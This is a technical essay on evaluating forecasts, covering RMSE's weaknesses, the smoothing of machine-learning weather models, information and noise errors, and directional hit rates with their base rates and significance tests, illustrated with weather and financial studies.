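In a survey of 145 experts published in 1982, practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure for comparing forecasting methods, and academics preferred it even more strongly (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992, *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*). Surveys collected by Gneiting show that business use of squared error then fell, from 27% in 1982 to between 6% and 10% in three later surveys, the last from 2007. Use of absolute percentage error rose from 9% to about half. Absolute percentage error is a questionable replacement because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's average percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's.

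Armstrong and Collopy criticised RMSE as a way to compare methods across many different series. In a large forecasting competition of 1982, one method had the lowest RMSE over 1,001 series, and a researcher declared it the most accurate. The statistician Chris Chatfield later found that five of the series had almost entirely determined the RMSE rankings. RMSE is in the units of the data, so a series measured in millions affects it far more than one measured in hundreds.

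To see how much this matters, Armstrong and Collopy took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition, split each set into five groups, and ranked 11 to 13 forecasting methods in each group. A reliable measure should produce similar rankings across groups. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.70 for a much cruder measure, the share of series on which a method beat the no-change forecast. They calculated that RMSE would need 170 series to be as reliable as the cruder measure was with 18.

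They did not extend this verdict to forecasts of a single series, where units are not mixed. Large errors still count heavily, however. In the example with outcomes of 0 and 10, the one case in five with an outcome of 10 accounts for 12.8 of the mean squared error of 16. Whether that is a fault depends on what is being forecast. Armstrong and Collopy thought RMSE might suit floods, power shortages and the cash flow of a weak company, where large misses do disproportionate harm, and they rated it the most relevant to decisions of their six measures.

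### Why smooth forecasts have a lower RMSE

Suppose a storm of strength 1 strikes one cell of a weather map, and the forecast puts it in the next cell. The squared error is 1 in the cell where the storm struck and 1 in the cell where it was forecast, for a total of 2. A forecast of no storm anywhere has a total of 1. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the misplaced storm counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

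A blurred forecast has a lower average squared error than one that picks a single cell. If the storm is equally likely to strike either cell, forecasting half a storm in each gives a total squared error of 0.5 every time. Forecasting the whole storm in one cell gives 0 or 2 with equal chances, an average of 1. Half a storm in each cell is the correct mean, although that pattern will never occur.

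Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blurring is best. If the real quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with it, and both average zero, the expected squared error is

MSE = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

As in Murphy's decomposition, MSE is lowest when the forecast's spread is ρ times the real one, which gives an MSE of 1 − ρ². A forecast that keeps the realistic spread, σ = 1, has an MSE of 2(1 − ρ).

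| Correlation | RMSE with the best spread | RMSE with a realistic spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Making a forecast vary realistically barely raises its RMSE when the correlation is high, but raises it a lot when the correlation is low. The last row shows why, as weather forecasters know well, a realistic long-range forecast can have a higher RMSE than the climatological average. As a forecast looks further ahead, its correlation with the actual weather fades to zero. If the model still produces realistic weather, its error is then effectively the difference between two random days. The two vary independently, so their variances add up to 2 and the RMSE is √2, or 1.41. Forecasting the climatological average every time gives an RMSE of 1, because only the actual weather varies. The realistic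 forecast's RMSE is therefore 41% higher, though neither forecast has any skill left. It is already higher once the correlation drops below 0.5.

The calculation applies separately to weather patterns of each size. Subich and colleagues split the global map into waves of different lengths, whose squared errors add up to the total. Patterns thousands of kilometres across are predictable for days, so a model that minimises squared error keeps them at nearly full strength. It weakens smaller patterns, and does so more the further ahead it forecasts. The researchers saw this while training a coarse version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the ratio of forecast strength to real strength closely followed the correlation.

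GraphCast is not unusual in this respect. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten machine-learning weather models of very different designs, each run from 30 start dates, and all those trained on squared error lost energy at small scales. Mayer and Yang note that solar forecasts optimised for squared error also lack very high and very low values.

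### What happens when training no longer rewards blur

Subich and colleagues changed the training target to remove the incentive. For a single scale, one can rewrite the squared error as

(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The first term penalises the wrong spread, and the second penalises imperfect correlation. Because the second term contains σ, a model can reduce that penalty just by shrinking its forecast. Their modified loss replaces this σ with the larger of σ² and 1. Shrinking the forecast below the real spread then no longer reduces the penalty, and the loss is lowest at σ = 1 whatever the correlation.

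They retrained an existing full-resolution GraphCast model with this loss, which took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and tested it on the weather of 2022. Their main result is that effective resolution, the smallest scale at which the model behaves realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures use different definitions. The first is the wavelength at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real energy. The retrained model never clearly crossed that threshold, so they instead used the wavelength below which its long forecasts contain too much energy. The improvement is large, but it can't be measured as precisely as the ratio of the two figures suggests.

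The forecasts of extremes are better evidence. In the summer of 2022, the original model made tropical cyclones too weak, and the error grew with lead time. Retraining removed most of this error, leaving the cyclones about as weak as in the weather analyses used to train the model. It did not improve the forecasts of where the storms would be. Five days ahead, both versions put Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Retraining also made forecasts of strong surface winds at North American weather stations more realistic, while forecasts of temperature extremes were already realistic.

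Extra training alone doesn't explain the change. Subich and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the same schedule with ordinary squared error, and its forecasts stayed blurred. The forecasts from a copy trained on absolute error also stayed blurred, though slightly less so at medium scales.

The increase in RMSE from sharper forecasts is harder to estimate, because Subich and colleagues measured it on averages of nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart. The RMSE of these averages changed little overall, though it was somewhat worse at short lead times and began to improve at long ones. But an average of nine sharp forecasts is itself fairly smooth, so this test hides most of the increase that a single sharp forecast would show. The table above gives a better idea of that increase. At a correlation of 0.5, going from the best spread to a realistic one raises RMSE by about 15%. Short-range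 rainfall forecasts also got worse on a score for the whole group of forecasts. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain being local and never negative, which makes it hard to represent as a sum of waves.

### Separating information from noise

If blurring can lower RMSE, a developer who sees RMSE fall needs to know whether the model has learned something or merely become more timid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading physics-based weather models, has proposed a way to tell. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, adapt an idea published the year before by Jie Feng, Zoltan Toth and colleagues. They work with departures from the climatological average and split the forecast into a part that lies along the real departure and a part at right angles to it. With the means removed, and with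 the symbols from Murphy's decomposition,

information error = |s_y − r·s_f|

noise error = s_f·√(1 − r²)

The squares of these two quantities add up to the squared error. The formulas are those of Murphy's decomposition with forecast and outcome swapped. Murphy's version measures how far a forecast's spread is from the best possible one, while this version measures how much of the real departure the forecast reproduces and how much unrelated variation it adds.

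If the correlation is 0.5 and the real standard deviation is 1, a realistic forecast has an information error of 0.50, a noise error of 0.87 and an RMSE of 1.00. Halving all its departures reduces the RMSE to 0.87. The noise error falls by half, to 0.43, but the information error rises to 0.75.

The split helped ECMWF judge a change to its own model. Its developers reduced the artificial mixing of air in the stratosphere, which they knew was too strong. The RMSE of wind forecasts outside the tropics rose in places, which would normally count against the change. Most of that increase was noise rather than information error, and it came mainly from the winds varying by a more realistic amount.

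Bonavita and Geer also compared GraphCast with ECMWF's physics-based model from March 2024 to February 2025. GraphCast had the lower RMSE for both pressure patterns about 5 km up and temperatures near the ground. When they were compared on information error, GraphCast was still better at 5 km, by about 12 hours of forecast range, but the physics-based model was as good or better near the ground. Much of GraphCast's RMSE advantage near the ground therefore came from forecasts that varied less. Subich and colleagues saw little smoothing in GraphCast's surface temperatures, but they looked at the full temperature, which depends strongly on the height of the ground. Both models were scored against ECMWF's own analysis, and Bonavita and Geer accept that independent observations would sometimes be a safer standard.

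Bonavita and Geer's broader claim, that information error measures a skill which later processing cannot improve, goes too far, because simply multiplying every departure by a constant changes the information error. In the example above, doubling the realistic forecast reduces its information error to zero, although doing so adds no information and raises the RMSE to 1.73. They consider such gaming unlikely and advise developers to watch the forecast's spread as well.

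The problem affects one of their main results. ECMWF runs an ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, alongside a single forecast from its best estimate of the current weather. Ten days ahead, the ensemble average had a correlation of just over 0.7 with the real pressure patterns, and the single forecast had about 0.6. Yet the single forecast had more "information", defined as the forecast's spread times its correlation, by 626 units to 549. Bonavita and Geer conclude that it has more fundamental skill. But stretching the ensemble average to the spread of the single forecast would raise its information to more than 700 and reverse the order. Rescaling cannot change the correlation, so it is the safer guide to what a user could extract from each forecast. Information and noise errors are more useful for explaining why RMSE changed than for deciding which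 forecast a user could extract more from.

### Who needs the smooth forecast?

A smooth forecast map can give the correct mean at every point and still show a pattern that no atmosphere would produce. A mean summarises many possible days, so it is naturally flatter than any one of them. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the user needs the mean at each point or a realistic pattern across the whole map.

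Someone who needs one number for one place is usually better off with the smooth forecast. Random detail in a ten-day forecast does not help a household decide what to wear next Thursday or a company add up its expected sales. For these users RMSE is the right measure, and a forecaster is right to shrink uncertain forecasts towards the average. Bonavita and Geer agree that total error will always matter most to the people who use forecasts.

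The mean can mislead users who put the forecast through a further calculation. The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. If the wind is equally likely to be 4 or 8 metres per second, the mean speed is 6, and its cube is 216. The average of the two cubes is 288, so using the mean speed gives a result 25% too low. A wind farm operator should either ask for the mean of the power itself or run the calculation on several realistic forecasts and average the results. The problem is worse for flood models and storm warnings. If damage starts at three-quarters of a storm's full strength, a mean forecast that shows half a storm in each of two cells will never trigger a warning.

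A single sharp forecast only partly solves the problem, since it may show a storm of the right strength in the wrong county. An ensemble of realistic forecasts serves both groups better, because its members show what could happen and how often, and their average is a smooth forecast for anyone who wants the mean.

Traditional weather centres build a realistic model first and then correct its output for users, so they can judge the two steps separately. Training a machine-learning model on squared error combines the two steps. When such a model beats a physics-based one on RMSE, a fair comparison requires using earlier data to recalibrate both to the spread that minimises squared error, and then checking how much of the lead remains.

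## What does a hit rate show, and when does it mislead?

Some decisions depend more on which way a quantity will move than on how far. A central bank deciding whether to raise or lower its interest rate by a quarter of a point wants to know whether inflation will rise. A company may decide to produce 3% more if it expects the economy to grow. Blaskowitz (2009), in *A Forecast Evaluation of PCA-Based Adaptive Forecasting Schemes*, gives both as examples where a forecast of direction is useful in itself.

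RMSE can be a poor guide for these users. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a case study for teachers, imagines a variable that rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster predicts a fall of 0.5 each time and has an RMSE of 1 and a hit rate of 0%. Another predicts a rise of 100.5 each time and has an RMSE of 100 and a hit rate of 100%. Only the second would have led a trader to bet in the right direction. But the 100% hit rate isn't evidence of skill, because anyone who predicted a rise every time would have scored the same.

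### Up or down from where?

A hit rate needs a starting point from which to measure the move. The natural one is the last actual value. The forecast counts as a hit if

sign(forecast for t − actual at t−1) = sign(actual at t − actual at t−1)

Some studies subtract the previous forecast instead:

sign(forecast for t − forecast for t−1) = sign(actual at t − actual at t−1)

Suppose yesterday's forecast was 104, yesterday's actual price was 100, and today's forecast is 102. Today's forecast is 2 above the last actual price but 2 below the last forecast. If the price then rises to 101, measuring from the last actual price gives a hit, and measuring from the last forecast gives a miss. A trader can use the first measure because they can buy at 100, not at 104.

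The second definition also has odd effects on simple forecasts. The no-change forecast predicts no direction under the first definition, but under the second it scores a hit whenever two moves in a row go the same way, because each forecast differs from the one before by the previous period's move. A constant bias has no effect under the second definition because it cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the next. Shifted, the invented forecast that was always 4 too high, got four directions out of eight right when measured from the last actual value, but would get every direction right when measured from its own previous forecast.

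A short note, *Turning-point errors and directional errors in forecasting*, warns that people sometimes confuse turning-point errors with directional errors. McIntosh and Dorfman (1991) define them separately in *Qualitative Forecast Evaluation*. Direction depends on two values, the last one and the next, while a turning point depends on three, since a peak is a rise followed by a fall and a trough is a fall followed by a rise. A turning-point error means either missing a turn or predicting one that doesn't come.

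For a forecast one step ahead, a wrong direction is always a turning-point error too, because the forecaster already knows the previous move. But a forecaster can have a high hit rate and still miss every turn. Suppose an economy expands for 18 quarters, shrinks for 2 and then expands for another 20. A forecaster who always expects the last direction to continue is right in 38 of the 40 quarters, a hit rate of 95%, but misses both turning points. Anyone who needs warning of recessions also needs to know how many turns the forecaster caught and how many false alarms there were.

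### The direction table

Every up-or-down forecast falls into one of four groups, according to what the forecaster said and what happened. Take a market that rises 70% of the time, and a forecaster who says "up" 80% of the time but chooses the occasions at random. In 100 periods, the expected counts are:

| | Market rose | Market fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "up" | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Forecast "down" | 14 | 6 | 20 |
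| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The hits are the 56 correct "up" calls and the 6 correct "down" calls, so the forecaster scores 62% without knowing anything. In general, if p_y is the share of outcomes that are up and p_f the share of forecasts that are up, the hit rate to expect without skill is

P* = p_y·p_f + (1 − p_y)(1 − p_f)

The first term is the chance that an "up" call happens to coincide with a rise, and the second is the chance that a "down" call happens to coincide with a fall. In this market P* is 50% for someone who tosses a coin and 70% for someone who always says "up". An unskilled forecaster can therefore raise their expected hit rate by 20 points by switching from coin tosses to always saying "up".

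Comparing the hit rate with P* tests whether a forecaster knows anything, while comparing it with the base rate tests whether following the calls beats always predicting the more common direction. A forecaster can beat one benchmark without beating the other. Suppose someone else also says "up" 80 times, but 58 of those calls are right, as are 8 of the 20 "down" calls. The hit rate is 66%, above the 62% expected without skill. The market falls after 40% of the "down" calls, compared with 30% of the time overall, so the calls contain some information. But the market still rises after the other 60%, so ignoring the "down" calls and saying "up" every time would raise the hit rate to 70%.

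Falls can also outnumber rises. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) tested hourly forecasts of the US dollar against the Canadian dollar on 939 rises and 1,602 falls. Always predicting a fall would have scored 63.05%, so a model with a 60% hit rate would have beaten a coin toss but done worse than this fixed rule. The study's models beat the 63.05% benchmark at every horizon. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on rises and on falls. Always predicting the same direction scores exactly 50% on this measure, however uneven the split between rises and falls, and the models scored between 62.6% and 72.1%.

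### Testing for directional skill

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, turned the comparison with P* into a significance test that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of outcomes. If P is the actual hit rate, the statistic is

S = (P − P*) / √[V(P) − V(P*)]

where V(P) and V(P*) are the estimated sampling variances of the two hit rates. Without skill, S follows roughly a standard normal distribution in a large sample, so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

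The formula simplifies to something more familiar. Write 1 for "up" and 0 for "down" in both the forecasts and the outcomes, and let r_d be the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Then

S = r_d · n / √(n − 1)

which is almost exactly r_d times the square root of the number of cases. The forecaster with 66% has an r_d of 0.11. Over 100 periods S is 1.10, which is not significant, but the same record over 1,000 periods would give 3.45. As Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* points out, the statistic is undefined if all the forecasts or all the outcomes have the same sign. The test therefore has no verdict on "always up", for the same reason that correlation has none on the no-change forecast.

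The Economics Network's case study applies the test to two sets of 100 artificial forecasts:

| Forecast | MSE | RMSE | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.22 | 3.35 | 0.75 |
| Second | 44,557.97 | 211 | 10.05 |

The first set of forecasts shows no significant directional skill. The second has an RMSE 63 times as large but got every direction right, since its statistic of 10.05 is the highest possible with 100 cases. The example proves that perfect directional forecasts can have a very large RMSE, but because it is invented, it can't show how often the two measures conflict in practice.

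McIntosh and Dorfman recommend an older test by Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton, which suits small samples because it calculates exact probabilities. The test adds the hit rate on rises to the hit rate on falls. Without skill, the sum is 1 whatever the base rate. For example, always forecasting "up" gets all the rises right and none of the falls. For the forecaster with the 66% hit rate, the sum is 58/70 + 8/30, or 1.10.

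They applied it to seven sets of forecasts of US hog prices, scored on eight rises and four falls. "Always up" would have scored 8 out of 12, or 67%. (McIntosh and Dorfman print 0.750, which is a slip.) Three of the seven sets had exactly that hit rate:

| Hog-price forecast | Rises caught (of 8) | Falls caught (of 4) | Probability of doing this well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econometric model | 6 | 2 | 0.41 |
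| Minimum-variance combination | 5 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Expert opinion | 4 | 4 | 0.14 |

The experts predicted every fall but missed half the rises, which is stronger evidence of skill than the econometric model's record in a market that mostly rose. Twelve cases are too few to establish much, since even the best of the seven sets of forecasts, with nine hits, had a 7% probability of doing that well by chance.

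### An 80% hit rate and its base rate

*When Directional Accuracy Lies*, by Taizhen Cheung (July 2026), began with a model that seemed to predict the direction of share prices about 80% of the time. The model was TimesFM, Google's general-purpose forecasting model, which had been fine-tuned on share prices earlier in the project by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Later versions scored closer to 50%, which led Cheung to doubt the 80% figure rather than the lower ones.

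The exact figure was 77.8%, from only about 45 test windows. To recreate it on a larger scale, Cheung trained a model on the rising market of 2014 to 2023 and tested it on 2024 to 2026, using S&P 500 companies that had played no part in the training. These were the hit rates:

| Horizon in trading days | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always up" | 0.684 | 0.629 | 0.636 | 0.704 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.559 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.626 |
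| Difference | −0.125 | −0.103 | −0.106 | −0.078 |

At 128 days, about six months, the model's hit rate of 62.6% is better than a coin toss but almost 8 points worse than a rule that ignores the data. Guessing at random, with "up" chosen 80% of the time, would have scored 62.2%.

The main benchmark covered the members of the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ-100 over three successive test periods between 2020 and 2026, at seven horizons from 2 to 128 days. The fine-tuned model's hit rate minus that of "always up" ranged from −1.7 to +1.9 percentage points on S&P 500 shares and from −8.1 to +6.1 on the smaller NASDAQ set, and every confidence interval included zero. Without fine-tuning, TimesFM's hit rate was below the base rate at every horizon in both markets. Training a separate version for each industry gave worse results, probably because each version had less data.

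Fine-tuning reduced the mean absolute error from 16.31 to 15.15 (7%) on S&P 500 shares and from 26.44 to 25.15 (5%) on NASDAQ shares. The "always up" price forecast had errors of 15.56 and 24.91, so the tuned model was slightly better in the first market and slightly worse in the second, which Cheung counts as a tie. Fine-tuning produced no directional advantage, although it included a penalty for wrong directions.

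The evidence is weakest at 128 days, the horizon of the original claim. On S&P 500 shares, the tuned model's forecasts differed from "always up" in only 5, 5 and 20 cases in the three test periods. Because each difference is a "down" forecast, the model must have predicted "up" nearly every time. Its hit rate therefore stayed close to the base rate, and it made too few "down" forecasts to judge. Cheung accordingly claims no statistical significance for direction at this horizon.

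The benchmark also includes only companies that belonged to the indices at the end of the period. It leaves out companies that collapsed along the way, which raises the base rate and makes "always up" look better than it would have been for an investor at the time. Each model was trained from a single random starting point. Given these limits, a small directional skill remains possible, but the 80% hit rate is still unconvincing.

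### Clear differences in RMSE, none in direction

A larger comparison also found no directional skill, this time without a strong trend that could distort the result. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, Saidd (2026) trained nine kinds of neural network on hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices, to forecast up to 4 and up to 24 hours ahead. The study used 270 training runs to choose settings and another 648 to produce the results.

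The networks differed clearly on RMSE. ModernTCN had the lowest RMSE in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon, and 33 of the 36 pairwise differences between networks were statistically significant. The networks' hit rates, however, averaged 50.08% and ranged only from 49.6% to 50.9% across the 54 combinations of network, asset type and horizon.

RMSE and hit rate had little to do with each other. On four-hour forecasts of the Dow Jones index, the weakest network, an older design called LSTM, had an RMSE of 1,262 points, 11 times ModernTCN's 112. But at that horizon, LSTM's average hit rate on share indices was 49.9%, close to ModernTCN's 50.3%.

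Saidd measured direction from the previous forecast, not from the last actual price. The hit rates therefore show whether the networks could predict the direction of each hourly step, but not whether they could predict if the price would be higher after 24 hours than at the start. This definition also helps to explain LSTM's result, because a large constant error in the price level cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from another.

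Saidd offers two explanations for the 50% hit rate. The direction of hourly prices may be unpredictable, or training on squared error may have produced forecasts so close to no change that their signs are mostly noise. The experiment can't distinguish between them. The RMSE ranking also compares the nine networks only with each other, not with a no-change forecast, so it doesn't show whether the best of them had learned anything useful about prices.

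### Predictable direction without a predictable average

Direction can be partly predictable even when the average return is not. Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold showed why in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* (2006). Volatility, the typical size of price swings, is much easier to predict than the average return, because turbulent periods tend to last for a while. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

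probability of a rise = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose the mean monthly return is always 0.5%, so that nobody can forecast it any better than by naming that constant:

| Expected volatility (σ) | Probability of a rise |
|---|---|
| 2% | 60% |
| 4% | 55% |
| 8% | 52% |

The market usually rises in a calm month because its average return, though small, is positive and large relative to the swings. As volatility increases, the probability of a rise falls towards 50%. If the average return is zero, that probability is 50% whatever the volatility.

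A hit rate can't detect this kind of skill. The probability of a rise never drops below 50% in the example, so the best call is "up" every month and the hit rate equals the base rate. The forecaster can tell a 60% month from a 52% month, but both are recorded as "up". Christoffersen and Diebold warned that the usual tests of market timing would probably miss this skill too. They expected the effect to be strongest over intermediate horizons, because the drift is tiny compared with the swings over a single day, and volatility becomes hard to predict over a year. A user who wants to benefit needs probabilities instead of up-or-down calls.

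### Weighting hits by the size of the move

A hit on a move of 0.1% counts as much as a hit on a crash. In the example of eight price changes, this is why Small-moves could have more hits than Cautious and still earn less.

Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, argue that a directional score should take account of how far the outcome moved as well as which way. The simplest version adds the size of the move for every hit and subtracts it for every miss. The result is exactly the sign-trading return. When forecast and outcome have the same sign, sign(f)·y is the size of the move, and when the signs differ it is minus the size. One can also express it as a rate, by dividing the total size of the moves called correctly by the total size of all moves, which is 14 points in the example:

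| Forecast | Hit rate | Size-weighted hit rate | Sign-trading return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 71% | 6 |
| Bold | 100% | 100% | 14 |
| Small-moves | 75% | 57% | 2 |
| Shifted | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Weighting each forecast by the size of the move puts Cautious ahead of Small-moves. The weighted rate still needs a benchmark, because in a rising market, always forecasting "up" also gets the direction right for more than half of the total movement.

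The general form of the measure gives each of the four groups in the direction table its own value, and these values need not be symmetrical. For example, some investors sell put options, a kind of insurance against a fall in the market, when the forecast is "up" and hold cash otherwise. A false "up" can cost them far more than a false "down". A central bank could fill in the same table with its estimates of the harm from each mistake.

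A hit rate doesn't depend on the size of the forecasts, so one wild forecast has little effect on it. In his thesis, Blaskowitz compared 100 versions of a model that predicted a two-year euro interest rate five days ahead, with 80 forecasts from each version in late 2001. One version ranked 65th on mean squared error and 47th on the money that its directional calls would have earned. Its 14th forecast was wildly implausible. Removing that date from every version's record moved this version up to 4th on squared error but left it 47th on earnings.

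Not penalising a wild forecast is an advantage for a trader who looks only at the sign, but a company that would have planned its budget around that forecast has good reason to want it penalised. The weighted score is still sensitive to extreme outcomes, since one crash can outweigh months of small moves.

A forecast can also get the direction right and still be far from the actual figure. In *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023) examined forecasts of growth and inflation by Thailand's central bank and two other official bodies from 2001 to 2021. All three had some skill at predicting direction. When the outcome also had to fall within a band of ±0.5% around the forecast to count as a success, they were at best little better than intelligent guesswork.

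### How many cases does a hit rate need?

Each call is either right or wrong, so a hit rate is subject to the same sampling error as an opinion poll. With n independent cases and a true hit rate of p, its standard error is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ]

For p near 50%, this is 5 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.6 points with 1,000. A hit rate has to be about two standard errors from 50% to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, which requires roughly these numbers of cases:

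| Observed hit rate | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 96 |
| 55% | 384 |
| 53% | 1,067 |
| 52% | 2,401 |
| 51% | 9,604 |

A record of 1,067 cases is a little over four years of daily forecasts, 89 years of monthly ones or 267 years of quarterly ones. Even with that many cases, a forecaster whose true hit rate is 53% has only about an even chance of a significant result, because the observed rate will fall below 53% about half the time by chance. An 80% chance requires about 2,200 cases. Cheung's original 45 windows were far too few, since with a base rate of 70%, "always up" could easily have scored from 57% to 83% on a sample that small.

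These numbers assume that the cases are independent, but in economic data they often aren't. Forecasts of the next 128 days made on two consecutive days share 127 days, so they will usually be right or wrong together. In *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014) found in simulations that the Pesaran-Timmermann test and similar ones far too often indicate skill where there is none when successive cases are correlated. They recommend tests that allow for the correlation, including one that estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data.

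Adding more shares helps less than one might expect, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If the hits on any two shares have a correlation of ρ, then n shares over the same period are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.3, 500 shares are worth about three.

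## How can a forecast call the direction correctly and barely lower RMSE?

Saidd's neural networks differed clearly on RMSE but hardly at all on direction. Weak forecasts usually show the opposite pattern, with clear differences on direction and small ones on RMSE. When the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is small, the trading return and the edge over a coin toss in calling direction grow roughly in proportion to the correlation, while the reduction in RMSE grows in proportion to its square. Halving the correlation therefore leaves about half the directional edge but only a quarter of the improvement in RMSE.

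### Four scores from one correlation

Take changes that average zero, and a forecast that has a correlation of r with them and already has the best level and scale. Murphy's decomposition then gives an R² of r² against the no-change forecast, so RMSE is lower by

1 − √(1 − r²)

which is about r²/2 when r is small.

The hit rate depends on the shape of the distributions as well. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal and both average zero,

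hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a geometric argument from 1899. When forecast and outcome are both measured in standard deviations, the outcome is r times the forecast plus independent noise. If the forecast is plotted on one axis and the noise on the other, each in units of its own standard deviation, the points form a round cloud, so the share of points in any wedge from the centre is its angle divided by 360°. With no correlation, forecast and outcome have the same sign in two wedges of 90° each. A correlation of r widens each wedge by the angle whose sine is r. For r = 0.5 that angle is 30°, so the two wedges cover 240° and the hit rate is 66.7%.

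The sign-trading return follows from the same assumptions. A forecast z standard deviations from zero implies an expected outcome of r·z·s_y, so a trade on its sign earns r·|z|·s_y on average, and the average of |z| is √(2/π), or 0.80. The squared return is y² whether the trade wins or loses, which determines the variance. With a safe rate of zero, the result for each period is

Sharpe ratio = 0.80r / √(1 − 0.64r²)

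Trading in proportion to the forecast, instead of one unit at a time, gives a slightly higher Sharpe ratio. Firoozye and Koshiyama showed in *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) that this ratio is r/√(1 + r²), a result that *Breaking the Trend* (2025) also uses.

| Correlation | Fall in RMSE | Hit rate | Sharpe ratio, sign trading | Sharpe ratio, proportional trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
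| 0.05 | 0.1% | 51.6% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 53.2% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 56.4% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 66.7% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The Sharpe ratios are per period and before trading costs. A forecast that lowers RMSE by about one part in 800 gives a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.04, which is about 0.6 over a year of 252 independent trading days.

Forecasts of share prices belong in the top rows. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) states that researchers typically report an out-of-sample R² below 1% for stock returns, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.1. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, also found only small predictive power for stock returns but considered it economically meaningful.

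Weak skill also takes longer to detect with squared error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.05 and the cases are independent. An evaluator needs about 1,600 cases for the expected correlation to lie two standard errors from no skill, 2,500 for the sign-trading return and 3,900 for the hit rate. Comparing squared errors with those of the no-change forecast takes about 6,400 cases, even if the forecast is already scaled to minimize squared error. With one case per trading day, that is about 25 years, compared with about six for the correlation.

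All of this assumes that the outcomes average zero. In a rising market, a trader whose forecasts are mostly positive makes money on average without any skill. Suppose the market's daily Sharpe ratio is 0.05, and the average forecast is positive and equal to the forecasts' standard deviation. Firoozye and Koshiyama's general formula then gives proportional trading a daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.035, even if the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is zero.

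### Forecasts that are too large

The table shows each forecast at its best scale. Multiply every forecast by k, and R² becomes

R² = r²(2k − k²)

The 2k comes from the overlap between forecast and outcome, which grows in line with the forecast's size. The k² is the forecast's own variance, which grows faster. For a correlation of 0.1:

| Size relative to the best size (k) | R² | Change in RMSE | Hit rate |
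|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75% | −0.4% | 53.2% |
| 1 | 1% | −0.5% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 53.2% |
| 3 | −3% | +1.5% | 53.2% |
| 5 | −15% | +7.2% | 53.2% |
| 10 | −80% | +34% | 53.2% |

Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number changes R² but not the correlation, the hit rate or any trade based on the forecast's sign. Forecasts at half the size that minimizes RMSE keep three-quarters of the gain in R², forecasts at twice that size lose all of it, and still larger forecasts make R² negative.

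When the correlation is weak, even forecasts twice the best size are very small. With a correlation of 0.1, the best forecasts vary only a tenth as much as the market, and forecasts that vary a fifth as much have no lower RMSE than a forecast of no change. The last row shows forecasts that vary as much as the market, which makes them look realistic.

Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, reach the same limit from the other direction. They model a forecast as a fraction of the true return plus independent noise, and ask what hit rate it needs to match a forecast of zero. The answer rises with the noise:

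| Noise, relative to the spread of returns | Hit rate needed to match a zero forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% |
| 0.8 | 64.8% |
| 1 | 75% |

If there is any more noise than that, no hit rate is high enough. Pfeffer and colleagues prove that, with normal distributions, the same thresholds apply to absolute error and to any other score that depends only on the size of the error and increases with it.

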